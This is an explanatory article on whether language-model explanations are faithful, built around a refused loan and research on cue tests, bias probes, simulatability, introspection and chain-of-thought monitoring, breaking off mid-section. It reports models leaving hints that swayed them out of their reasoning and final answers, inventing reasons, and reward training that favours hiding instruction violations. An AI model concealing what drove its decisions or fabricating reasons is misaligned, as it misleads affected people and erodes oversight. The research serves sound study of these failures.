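# Explanations by large language models: the unsolved problem of making them faithful, plausible, contrastive, comprehensible and contestable

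## What an explanation from a language model is supposed to do

Explainable AI is the branch of computer science that tries to show people why an automated system produced its output. Most of its older methods return numbers, charts or rules. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, can explain another system's decision or their own in ordinary prose. That prose is fluent whether or not it is right, so researchers have tried to define what a reader needs from such an explanation. It should give the real reasons, get the facts right, take a form the reader finds reasonable and can use, and answer the question the reader had. Meeting all these needs in one explanation remains an open problem.

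### One refused loan

*Making Sense of the Unsensible* (Herrera, 2025), a survey of explanation for language models, illustrates the problem with a loan application. A lender uses a machine-learning model to score applications and rejects one applicant. Separate software then computes how much each fact about the applicant changed the score: a credit score of 580 (−0.35), an annual income of $25,000 (−0.25), existing debt of $10,000 (−0.15) and length of employment (+0.10). Negative numbers mark facts that lowered the chance of approval. Such a list is called a feature attribution. Herrera's example uses SHAP, the most common method for producing one.

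The applicant asks a chatbot why the lender refused. The chatbot gives credit score as the main reason and income as the second, mentions long employment as a point in the applicant's favour, and suggests improving both the score and the income. The applicant then asks how a higher income would have affected the decision. The chatbot answers that an income of about $43,000 would probably have led to approval.

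Herrera presents the exchange as a sign of what language models do well. It reads well, but it does less well when judged by the criteria on the list.

| What the applicant reads | What the attributions contain |
|---|---|
| A credit score of 580 counted most against the application | The same value, direction and rank |
| 580 is below the usual minimum for approval | No minimum of any kind |
| An income of $25,000 also counted against it | The same value and direction, ranked second |
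| That income is low next to similar applicants | No figures for other applicants |
| Nothing about debt | Debt of $10,000, at −0.15 |
| Over 6 years of employment helped | A positive value, but no number of years |
| About $43,000 would probably bring approval | No result for any other income |

Oddly, the reply omits debt but includes employment, which moved the score less. An applicant would think that two things counted against the application when three did. The usual minimum and the six years may well be true, since both could be in the lender's files, but neither is in the list. *How good is my story?* (2024), a study of how to grade such narratives, treats these additions separately, as assumptions that the language model injects and that nobody can check against the SHAP table.

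### What SHAP values can and cannot support

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP, short for SHapley Additive exPlanations. The calculation starts from the model's average prediction, the best guess about an applicant of whom nothing is known. It then reveals the facts one at a time and records how far the expected prediction moves at each step. The size of a step can depend on the order, because income may matter less once the debt is known, so SHAP averages over every possible order. For a model with n features, the value of feature i is

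φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S and i) − f(S) ]

where S runs over all sets of the other features, |S| is the number of features in the set, and f(S) is the expected prediction when only the facts in S are known. The values add up exactly to the gap between this prediction and the average one. Herrera's four sum to −0.65, so if his list is complete, the applicant scored 0.65 below average on whatever scale the lender's model uses.

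Lundberg and Lee proved that only one set of values adds up in this way, gives no credit to absent features and never lowers a feature's credit when its contribution grows. But the proof assumes a fixed method for computing a prediction when some facts are missing, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) explains. Different methods can give different SHAP values for the same refusal.

An attribution compares the applicant's actual income with a population of incomes averaged together, so it has no entry for any other single income, such as $43,000. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a stronger result that applies to reasonably flexible models, such as neural networks. Two such models can share the same SHAP values and respond in completely different ways when a feature changes, so a person who reasons from the values alone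 may do no better than a random guess. So even the chatbot's milder advice, that a higher income would help, does not follow from the −0.25.

Linear models, which multiply each feature by a fixed weight and add up the results, are an exception. If the features are independent, the SHAP value is just the weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the average value. But calculating the weight for income requires the average income, which Herrera's list doesn't include. If the average is $45,000, an attribution of −0.25 implies a weight of 0.0125 per thousand dollars, and an extra $18,000 adds 0.225 to the score. If the average is $35,000, the weight doubles and the extra income adds 0.45. Whether either increase would change the decision depends on how far below the cut-off the applicant fell, which the lender would also have to reveal.

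The straightforward remedy is to rerun the scoring model with $43,000 and every other input unchanged. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend repeated queries like this. Herrera's chatbot may have run one, but nothing in his example indicates that it did.

### Five requirements that come apart

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what produced the model's answer. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation seems to readers. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, criticized researchers for often conflating the two and argued that this was dangerous. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's real reasoning. A convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible outcome in that case.

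They also argued that nobody can measure faithfulness by asking readers, because a reader who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and not need the explanation. Readers can report how plausible an explanation seems. *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models* (2023) reports that a general audience found narratives written from SHAP values the more convincing interpretation in 93.2% of cases, which is strong evidence of plausibility but no evidence of faithfulness.

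A language model's narrative can differ widely from the attributions it is meant to explain. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, Pratama and Tseng (2026) gave a small language model the attributions for a 34-year-old who earned $92,000 and wanted to borrow the same amount for a business venture. The scoring model put the risk of default at 94%. The narrative gave age, income and the venture as reasons for the high risk, although according to the attributions all three had lowered it. It omitted the size of the loan, which had raised the risk about three times as much as anything else. This is a single case, so it gives no error rate, and the language model had 2.7 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

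Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, had five language models narrate SHAP values for 100 unfavourable decisions from each of four datasets on credit, employment and education. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got the direction of a feature's influence right 98.6% of the time, while the two smallest models got it right 71% and 76% of the time. Most of the errors presented a feature that had counted in the person's favour as a reason for the unfavourable decision. The researchers call a statement that sounds reasonable but contradicts the attributions a "plausible falsehood". Better models make fewer of them, but a reader who sees only the narrative can't tell which sort of model wrote it.

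Faithfulness also comes in degrees. Jacovi and Goldberg thought strict faithfulness was probably impossible, since every explanation simplifies, and called for ways to measure whether an explanation is faithful enough. The chatbot's reply about the loan is fairly faithful about the credit score and less so about the debt.

An explanation is truthful if what it states about the world or the input is correct, which is separate from whether it is faithful. Suppose a credit bureau has confused two people, and the applicant's real score is 710. The statement that a score of 580 counted most against the application is then faithful, because the scoring model did use 580, but false about the applicant. An explanation can also be unfaithful while using true information, as when "The lender refused mainly because you owe $10,000" refers to a real debt that wasn't the main reason. Some narratives are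 neither faithful nor truthful. When all the leading features pointed towards a student passing, two of the models in Van den Bulck and colleagues' study made up weaknesses to fit the bad outcome, and wrote that students with no failed classes had faced challenges in the past.

A contrastive explanation, in Herrera's summary, answers why this output occurred and not that one. The alternative output is called the foil. For the loan applicant the foil is approval, and the $43,000 reply addresses it with a counterfactual, a changed version of the input. The reply is therefore contrastive, but nothing shows that it is faithful. The SHAP list has the opposite problem, because it explains why the prediction for this application differs from the average prediction, and an average application might not be approved either. Van den Bulck and colleagues came closer to the right foil by giving their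 language models typical values for accepted applicants instead of for everyone.

Comprehensibility is how well the intended reader can understand and use an explanation. The raw SHAP list is as faithful as any explanation in Herrera's example, but it isn't comprehensible, because few loan applicants know what −0.35 means. A clear explanation can still be hard to believe. One of the four datasets holds German loan records from the 1970s, and the scoring model trained on it counts the lack of a checking account in the applicant's favour. "Having no checking account helped you" is short, clear and faithful, but most people would suspect a mistake. GPT-4o mini, one of the smaller models in the study, never described this fact and two similar ones correctly.

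Some definitions of plausibility include part of comprehensibility. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) defines a plausible explanation as one that fits human reasoning and understanding. Herrera's introduction also describes a plausible explanation as both understandable and convincing, but he treats comprehensibility as a separate requirement when he discusses measurement. The German checking account example is a reason to keep the two separate.

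Herrera's list changes in other ways. In his abstract he names four dimensions: faithfulness, truthfulness, plausibility and contrastivity. He includes all four in the heading of the section that defines them, but then refers to three concepts, leaving out truthfulness. After the loan example he lists four again, with comprehensibility in place of truthfulness. For tasks such as summarising, he also extends faithfulness to include agreement with the source text, which overlaps with his definition of truthfulness.

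This looseness is common in the field. In *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences. Only 11% formally defined what they wanted explanations to achieve, while 56% claimed to evaluate faithfulness. Moshkovitz and colleagues consider faithfulness usually necessary but rarely sufficient. For instance, a counterfactual can match the model's behaviour perfectly and still be useless because it would require the applicant to be younger.

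### Where the explanation comes from

How far anyone can check these requirements depends on what the language model is explaining. In Herrera's dialogue it narrates another system's attributions, which exist as a list separate from the prose, so checks are easy to automate. Pratama and Tseng propose three: every feature in the narrative must come from the supplied list, its direction must match, and the most important feature must appear. The chatbot's first reply to the loan applicant would pass all three, so passing them requires little. *Distilling Black-Box Machine Learning into a Small, Self-Explaining Language Model* (2026) uses a stricter audit for predictions about students. Every number in the prose must trace back to the attributions, and the contributions must add up to the stated estimate. The six years and the $43,000 would both fail this audit.

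The list of SHAP values is only an account of the scoring model. Pratama and Tseng compared SHAP with LIME, another attribution method, on their own credit system. The two methods had eight of their top ten features in common, but ordered them differently and ranked different features first. Past defaults in that system had SHAP values near zero because the loan grade already reflected them. A narrative that left out past defaults would match the attributions but could mislead an applicant whose bad grade came from an old default.

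In a shorter example, Herrera describes a language model that makes the loan decision itself and then explains it, citing a missed payment and heavy use of available credit. This is a self-explanation, not a summary of a list, and as Agarwal and colleagues point out, there is no record of the true explanation to compare it with. The model has also learned from a vast amount of human writing how explanations usually sound. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2024), in *Properties and Challenges of LLM-Generated Explanations*, examined 200 of GPT-4's answers and found explanations in 137. Of these, 79 picked out contributing factors and 86 contained illustrations such as examples. People explain things this way too. Someone who shows that 12 divided by 4 is 3 by sharing out a pizza is helping the listener understand, and probably worked out the answer another way.

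A chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer, is also a self-explanation. Unlike an explanation written afterwards, it can influence the answer, because the model produces the answer with the reasoning already in front of it. The text alone does not show whether it did. A model may have settled on refusal before it wrote anything about income. Researchers can test for this, for example by cutting the reasoning short to see if the answer changes.

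### The problem as Herrera states it

Herrera writes that language models can already produce fluent reasons and simple counterfactuals, but that "audience-aware, multi-layered, and contestable explanations" still need research. He also wants explanations to be more faithful, plausible, contrastive and comprehensible.

An audience-aware explanation suits the person who receives it. The applicant needs plain words about the debt, while a regulator auditing the lender needs a log of the −0.15 and the version of the model that produced it.

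A multi-layered explanation describes one decision at several levels of detail, from a single sentence to the full attributions and any reruns of the model. The levels have to agree. If a summary gives two reasons but the table below it lists three, readers may stop at the summary and miss one.

To be contestable, an explanation must give the applicant grounds to challenge the decision and a way to have it reversed. The chatbot's advice to raise the credit score and earn more is only recourse, a way to get a different decision in future, and it assumes that the refusal was right. If the score of 580 belongs to someone else, the applicant needs to know where the lender got it and who could correct it. The reply gives the score and its weight but leaves out both of these.

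## Testing whether an explanation gives the real reasons

Researchers have no record of a language model's real reasons to compare with its self-explanation, so they test faithfulness indirectly. According to *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023), they commonly change the input and see what happens to the answer.

Each test checks for something that should be true of a faithful explanation. If a fact changed the answer, the explanation should mention that fact. If the explanation gives the model's real criteria, a reader should be able to apply them to similar cases. Failing a sound test is evidence that an explanation is unfaithful. Passing is weaker evidence that it is faithful, because an explanation can include the fact the researchers checked and omit others they never thought of.

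### Planting a hint

In a cue test, researchers add a hint to the input and check whether the explanation mentions it. Turpin and colleagues introduced the method in 2023. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), Turpin's team added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer attributed to an expert. The models' answers followed these features, but their chains of thought never mentioned them.

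*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) applied the test to reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought. It used six kinds of hint on multiple-choice questions. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. In another experiment, reinforcement learning that rewarded final answers led models to exploit hints more often, but their chains of thought mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

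Young repeated the main test on 12 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, with 498 questions. Each model first answers a question without a hint. Young then adds a hint that points to a randomly chosen wrong answer and asks again. A case counts as influenced only if the model switches to that particular wrong answer, and the score is

faithfulness rate = influenced cases in which the chain of thought acknowledges the hint / all influenced cases

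A model that ignores a hint has nothing to acknowledge, so those cases drop out. Young was left with 10,276 influenced cases. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, the rate was 69.7% overall and ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The size of the model explained almost none of the difference. The type of hint mattered a lot, and so did the judge:

| Hint in favour of the wrong answer | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to a keyword search backed by three other models |
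|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly chose it in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes it | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| A tag in the question's metadata marks it as correct | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects it | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got it from the answer key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

Both columns grade the same chains of thought. The keyword search counts any mention of the professor's belief, whereas Claude judged whether the reasoning depended on it. A chain of thought that mentions the professor's view, says the problem will be solved independently and then reaches the professor's answer could pass the keyword search but fail Claude's check. Published rates are therefore hard to compare. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, nearly double what Chen and colleagues found. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints,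 possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement.

Another of Young's results matters more to a loan applicant, who would normally see only the final answer. By a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the chains of thought acknowledged the hint, but only about 28.6% of the final answers did. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. A lender using such a model could have a log in which a branch manager's opinion decided the case, but send the applicant a letter that doesn't mention that opinion.

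Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that an explanation that omits the hint may only be incomplete, since any readable text has to leave out most of a model's computation. They ran a cue test on three small models, and at least 80% of the chains of thought failed. Replacing the failed chains with three dots changed more than 20% of the answers in many settings, so those chains had contributed to the answer without mentioning the hint.

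They also sampled many chains of thought for each question. With the professor hint, one model had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning the hint at least once in 16 attempts, while the other two stayed below 50%. Extra attempts made little difference when the hint was in metadata or formatting.

This is a good reason not to treat every omission as a false account. But an applicant who receives one explanation gains nothing from the 15 others that the model might have written, and a reason that reversed the decision is too important to omit for brevity. The three-dots test also shows only that the text affected the answer. *Thought Branches* (2025) raises the possibility that a hint could work through the text by slightly biasing many steps, and the reader would still not learn of the hint.

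### Inserting a word

In *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023) devised a test that inserts an ordinary word or short phrase into the input and checks whether the answer changes. If it does, the explanation of the new answer should mention the inserted text. For example, if adding "temporary" before "job" turns a loan approval into a refusal, the explanation should mention that the job is temporary. The test doesn't need hints such as a professor's opinion or a leaked answer key, which most loan files don't contain.

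In their own example, a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. The first sentence describes a man in a black suit playing an instrument with his symphony. The second is "A tall person in a suit", and the model answers "neutral" because not all men are tall. The researchers then change the second sentence to "A tall person in a blue suit". The model switches to "contradiction", which is correct because the suit is black. But its explanation is that a man is not a tall person, and it doesn't mention the colour.

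To find such words, Atanasova and colleagues trained a second model to propose insertions, and tried four candidates at each of four positions in every input. They also tried random adjectives and adverbs. Together, the two searches found an insertion that changed the answer but was not mentioned in the explanation in up to 37% of cases on the sentence task, 52% on a task of spotting the statement that defies common sense, and 59% on commonsense questions. The models tested were small and based on one from 2020. The researchers warn that the figures are not overall rates of unfaithfulness, because they depend on how good the search is and cover only one kind of reason. An inserted word might also change the answer indirectly, by shifting the model's focus to another part of the input.

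The researchers also ran the reverse test, building a new input from the reasons in an explanation and checking whether the model gave the same answer. One model had justified "neutral" by writing that people who are talking are not necessarily having a chat. Given "People are talking" and "They are having a chat", it answered that the second followed from the first. On the common-sense statements, up to 40% of explanations failed this test.

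Later researchers have applied word insertion to large language models. In *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025), GPT writes the insertions to keep the sentences natural, and a program searches the explanation for the exact word inserted. Atanasova and colleagues checked 800 cases by hand and found no paraphrases that such a search would miss. Larger models can phrase the same idea in more ways, so the search is more likely to miss paraphrases in their explanations.

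### Factors that nobody planted

A lender or regulator wants to know which facts about applicants sway the model without appearing in its reasons. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for such facts in loan approvals, hiring and university admissions. A language model reads 30 applications and suggests attributes that might matter, such as religion or the formality of the writing. For each attribute, it then writes two versions of applications, one strengthening the attribute and the other weakening or removing it. The model under test decides on both versions.

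The researchers count how often the decision flips in each direction. If an attribute has no effect, the flips should roughly balance, so a significant imbalance is evidence that it influences the decision. They call the attribute an unverbalized bias if the model cites it as a reason in no more than 30% of the flipped cases. "Bias" here means any systematic shift in decisions, fair or unfair.

Two loan applications differed only in a single sentence about religious affiliation. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one, treating the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern, and approved the other, writing that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. Either explanation would look reasonable to an applicant who saw only one of them. Across 2,500 applications, Claude approved applicants with a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often, but it cited religion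 in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision had flipped.

Five of the seven models favoured women in loan decisions, by 1.5 to 2.8 points, but usually didn't cite gender. Two versions of Google's Gemma 3 favoured formally written applications by 3.3 and 4.4 points. In hiring, five models favoured women and five favoured people with Black-sounding names. Training a model to reason at length made no obvious difference to the number of unverbalized biases in loan decisions, which was the same for a reasoning model and a comparable model without that training.

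Effects of this size would leave most decisions unchanged. They add up across a lender's customers, but they don't show whether a particular applicant was refused because of informal writing. To find out, the lender would have to rerun that applicant's file with the wording changed.

The method also misses some biases. It tests only the attributes that the language model suggests, and a quality check removed 42% of these because the rewrites changed more than intended. When the researchers secretly planted biases in a model, the method found 85% of them. The method also counts dismissing a factor as citing it, so a model can pass if it calls an applicant's ethnicity irrelevant but is influenced by it anyway. Grok 4.1 Fast, which Arcuschin and colleagues rate as the most transparent model, often mentioned demographics in loan decisions but called them irrelevant.

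### Predicting the model's other answers

Simulatability is how well someone who has read an explanation can predict the model's answers on related inputs. It measures what an explanation gets right, which checks for a missing factor do not. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) bases a test of self-explanations on simulatability.

A model receives a case, such as a patient's record, and gives a diagnosis with an explanation. The researchers take another record from the same dataset that differs in at most two features. A separate predictor model receives both records and the first diagnosis, and predicts the first model's answer for the second patient, once without the explanation and once with it. The researchers then get the first model's actual answer and score both predictions.

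The predictor is often right without any explanation, since similar cases tend to get the same answer. Mayne and colleagues therefore measure the improvement as a share of the improvement that was possible:

normalized simulatability gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise a predictor's accuracy from 0.80 to 0.86, the raw gain is 0.06 out of a possible 0.20. The normalized gain is therefore 0.06/0.20 = 0.30, which means the explanations removed 30% of the predictor's errors. A rise from 0.90 to 0.96 is also a raw gain of 0.06, but the normalized gain is 0.60. A normalized gain of zero means the explanations didn't help, and a negative one means the predictor did better without them.

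Suppose a model refuses a loan applicant and cites only credit score and income as its reasons. Someone who reads this explanation will probably predict that the model would also refuse an otherwise identical applicant with no debt. If the model approves that applicant, the explanation has led the reader to a wrong prediction by leaving out debt, and this can be discovered without planting a hint.

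Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on 7,000 pairs of cases about health, employment, income, bank marketing and moral dilemmas. Every model's explanations improved predictions on average across five predictors, with normalized gains of 11% to 37%. The raw gains were 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. Explanations helped most with predictions of diabetes (43%) and least with moral dilemmas (6%).

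They also found that about 5% to 15% of explanations, depending on the model, were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors guessed wrong after reading them. In one traffic dilemma, driving straight on would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to drive on, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, the car should still have driven on by the same principle, but GPT-5.2 chose to swerve into the men. Nothing in its first explanation suggested that gender mattered. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same.

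Mayne and colleagues found that, in the income task, changes in education and occupation raised the risk of a misleading explanation, while changes in race, sex and age made no difference. They conclude that models mostly struggle to put their use of relevant facts into words, rather than conceal social bias. This does not necessarily conflict with the results of Arcuschin and colleagues, because the two methods are sensitive to different failures. A bias that shifts approvals by two or three points would hardly show up in the test Mayne and colleagues used.

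Simulatability also has weaknesses. The predictors were language models, so the scores don't measure how well people would predict the model's behavior. An explanation can score well without giving the real reason if it names a fact that usually accompanies the one the model used. And explanations can score well on average even when some are highly misleading.

Mayne and colleagues prefer their measure to cue tests partly because models increasingly ignore planted hints, leaving those tests with nothing to count. But the models in Young's study still switched to the hinted wrong answer in 20% to 45% of cases on average.

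### What the tests take for granted

Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues argue in *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) that tests which alter the input are unsuitable for self-explanations. Such tests rest on three assumptions that Jacovi and Goldberg identified in 2020, and Herrewijnen and colleagues think language models violate all three.

The model assumption is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. But a language model can give different answers, with different explanations, to the same prompt on different runs, so a single changed answer may be due to chance.

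The prediction assumption is that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. But removing a comma can change a language model's answer. If inserting the word "temporary" turns an approval into a refusal, the cause might be the word's meaning or merely the change in the text.

The linearity assumption is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each part contributes independently. But in a loan application, a debt of $10,000 may matter much more at one income than at another. A language model may also ignore the input and rely on what it learned in training. Some models still predict the sentiment of a text after researchers delete every word that expresses sentiment.

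These objections weaken the word-insertion test most. A search that tries 16 insertions per input and keeps any that flips the answer will also collect flips that have little to do with meaning. The explanation is then counted as unfaithful for not mentioning a word that may never have been a reason for the answer.

Cue tests are less affected by random changes in a model's answers, because Young counts only switches to the answer that the hint supports, whereas random changes would be spread across the other options. Some of the 10,276 cases may still be accidental. Researchers could roughly estimate how many by adding an irrelevant sentence instead of a hint and counting how many answers change.

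Arcuschin and colleagues handle chance differently, by averaging over hundreds or thousands of paired applications. Random flips should go in both directions about equally often, so they tend to cancel out. A rewrite may still change something besides the intended attribute, and the averages can hide interactions, for instance if formal writing helps only applicants with poor credit.

Herrewijnen and colleagues don't argue against simulatability directly. They set it aside in a footnote as a concept rooted in faithfulness and plausibility. The version used by Mayne and colleagues avoids much of the criticism. It takes its altered cases from real records and puts them into fixed templates, so incidental wording is less likely to affect the result. It also allows two features to change together, so it doesn't require them to act independently.

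Chance still lowers the score, and Mayne and colleagues estimated by how much for two models. A predictor that always knew the model's most likely answer would score 77.8% for Qwen3-32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B. The real explanations scored about 35% for each, so most of the shortfall must have other causes.

Simulatability tests assume that a model applies the same criteria to similar cases. If a model rejects one applicant because of debt and judges the next on different grounds, an accurate explanation of the first decision may be useless for predicting the second. The explanation would then fail the test, even though the inconsistency is in the model's decisions.

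### Whether models know their own reasons

Herrewijnen and colleagues also make the more basic claim that language models have no access to the processes that generate their outputs. A model produces its explanation the same way it produces its answer, with no extra information about how it reached that answer. If they are right, an accurate self-explanation is just a good guess that any well-informed observer could make.

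Mayne and colleagues tested whether self-knowledge plays a part in a model's self-explanations by replacing each one with an explanation from a different family of models that had given the same answer. The self-explanations were more informative than the replacements in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points of normalized gain, even when the outside model was stronger. Hidden chains of thought can't account for all of this advantage, because the Gemma 3 models have none and still showed it.

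Self-explanations have a consistent but small advantage over outside explanations. For the GPT-5 family, self-explanations scored 35.9% and outside explanations 31.7%. Across the five families, outside explanations provided 88% to 95% of the benefit of self-explanations. Most of what a reader learns from a model's explanation is therefore what another capable model would have guessed from the case and the answer.

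Other experiments give mixed evidence on whether language models have privileged access to themselves. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) compares such access to knowing that you are hungry without watching your own behaviour. In one study, a model seemed to show something similar by reporting its own sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random its word choices are, but a different model could infer the temperature equally well from the same prompt and text. In support of privileged access, *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) cites work in which models trained to predict their own behaviour did better than other models trained to predict it. In *Introspective Coupling* (2026), researchers trained models on fixed explanations while the models' behaviour drifted, yet the models' explanations followed the new behaviour.

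Even an accurate self-report may not come from introspection. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) holds that real introspection requires a model to have information that outsiders lack and to be examining its own processing. It discusses an experiment in which researchers trained models to make choices using randomly chosen weights, and the models could then report the weights. Ordinary models could not guess them, so the reports contained information that outsiders lacked. But the models might have recalled a fact about their preferences that training had stored, without observing any decision.

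People have a similar limitation. In experiments by Nisbett and Wilson in 1977, participants confidently gave reasons for their choices that were demonstrably not the causes. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), later psychologists qualified this result by proposing that people may be able to report the information they were considering, even if they can't observe how it produced a decision.

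The same distinction applies to language models. The refused applicant mainly needs to know whether the model used the debt and how much it mattered. A model could report that correctly without observing itself decide, so its explanations would not be worthless if it couldn't introspect. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the results on whether models have privileged access to their own states as mixed, and settling the question may require evidence from inside the models as well as from their behaviour.

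Models' reports about their own state deserve more suspicion. In *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, Szeider (2026) gave four leading models an impossible data-submission task in which the system rejected every attempt. With each action, the model had to rate its strain from 1 to 7. One available tool was described as clearing internal buffers and restoring equilibrium, but it had no effect on the task. After using it, the models lowered their ratings by 1.17 points on average. A neutral tool for checking the system's status had a smaller effect. The first tool's description was enough to produce the full drop, and telling the models to ignore such language did not suppress it in two of the four.

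These reports lack what Szeider calls semantic invariance: a faithful report should stay the same when only the wording around the task changes. The ratings may be inaccurate, or they may accurately track some internal state that the wording altered. Either way, they are not a guide to how the task is going. The experiment concerns reports of internal states rather than reasons for decisions, so it casts more doubt on a statement like "I am confident that this refusal is correct" than on one like "Your debt was too high".

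### Reasoning that models don't write down

A chain of thought can only reveal reasoning that the model does in writing. In OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) measured how well models solve problems without a chain of thought, and how well they can control what a chain of thought contains. Models that predicted text better after their initial training (those with lower perplexity) solved problems better without written reasoning. Some changes in architecture also improved performance without it. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase models' control over their chains of thought.

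The researchers describe both measures as imperfect, but conclude that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their chains of thought. In the LessWrong post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence for the link with perplexity and urges all leading developers to publish their own figures.

A loan decision is simple enough that a model may be able to weigh a credit score, an income and a debt without writing anything. If so, its chain of thought may have little effect on the decision and be closer to an explanation written afterwards. A chain of thought that mentions nothing improper is then weaker evidence that nothing improper influenced the decision. More capable models won't necessarily give more faithful explanations. Mayne and colleagues found that faithfulness improved with size among small models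 but showed no clear trend among the leading commercial ones.

Tests that compare decisions are less affected by this change. Paired applications can reveal that religion affected an approval whether or not the model wrote down any reasoning, and a predictor can test a two-sentence explanation as easily as a long one. But both tests require someone to run the model again on altered applications. A lender that has kept the model's chains of thought but not the exact version that made the decision can't do that when an applicant complains a year later.

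## Why convincing explanations can be wrong about the model

A loan applicant can't rerun the model, so they have to judge an explanation by how reasonable it sounds. Researchers can measure this too, and more easily than they can measure faithfulness. But the result depends on the explanation, the case and the reader, not on the process that produced the decision.

### How researchers measure plausibility

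Herrewijnen and colleagues describe two common ways to measure plausibility. In one, people rate the model's explanations. In the other, researchers compare the model's explanation with one that a person wrote for the same case, and count closer agreement as greater plausibility. Both methods have faults even for this purpose. Ratings vary with the rater's expertise, and when researchers use a single human explanation for comparison, a model scores lower for giving a different but equally valid one. People who label hate speech, for example, often disagree about both the label and the reasons for it.

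Neither reader ratings nor comparison with human explanations can detect unfaithfulness. Suppose two lenders refuse the same applicant, one because of debt and the other because of the applicant's postcode, and both send identical letters giving debt as the reason. Only the first lender's letter is faithful, but readers have no reason to rate the letters differently, and both match a loan officer's explanation equally well.

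*Mitigating Misleadingness in LLM-Generated Natural Language Explanations for Recommender Systems* (Maes, Michiels and Smets, 2025) gives a similar example. A service tells a user that it recommends *The Bourne Identity* because it is an action film about a spy, like others the user enjoys. These claims about the film and the user are true, but the system chose the film because other people who liked those spy films also liked this one.

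Asking people whether an explanation helped them understand the model doesn't establish that the explanation is faithful. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, showed people DeepSeek-R1's answers to exam problems with an explanation, and asked whether the explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. Responses were positive 56.5% of the time when the explanation was the reasoning R1 wrote before answering, and 83.0% of the time when a different model, DeepSeek-V3, wrote it afterwards. R1's reasoning may be unfaithful, but V3's explanation could only be a guess at how R1 had reached its answer.

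### How training can reward concealment

After a language model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further on human preferences. People compare pairs of responses, and a second model, called a reward model, learns to predict which response they would prefer. It takes a prompt x and a response y and returns a single number:

score = RM(x, y)

Developers then train the language model to produce responses that score higher. Agarwal and colleagues cite this training as one reason models' explanations sound so human.

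The formula includes nothing about how the model arrived at the response. Suppose a prompt contains information that would help with the task, along with an instruction not to use it. If the model follows the instruction, it may get the answer wrong. If it uses the information and discloses this, the answer is right but the violation is visible. If it uses the information but writes an ordinary derivation, the answer is right and the response looks just like a successful attempt to follow the instruction. The reward model can't distinguish these last two cases, the hidden violation and the successful attempt, so it scores them equally. Training then makes concealment more likely, whether or not the model has anything like an intention to deceive. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, a 2026 survey, calls this problem faithfulness bias.

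Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025), in *Truthful or Fabricated?*, tested how a reward model scores responses that admit to breaking an instruction. For each of 200 maths problems, they had a language model write one wrong response and two correct ones. One of the correct responses admitted using solutions that the instructions said not to use. The reward model preferred correct responses to wrong ones, but it gave the correct response with the admission a lower score than the one without. When the researchers removed the instruction, both correct responses scored highly. The reward model was therefore penalising visible rule-breaking rather than candour in general.

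### The Math Book and BiasQA experiments

Ferreira and colleagues then measured the effect of guiding a language model with a reward model. They used two small models, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and Llama 3.2 with 3 billion, and reported matching results for both. The figures below are for the 8B model.

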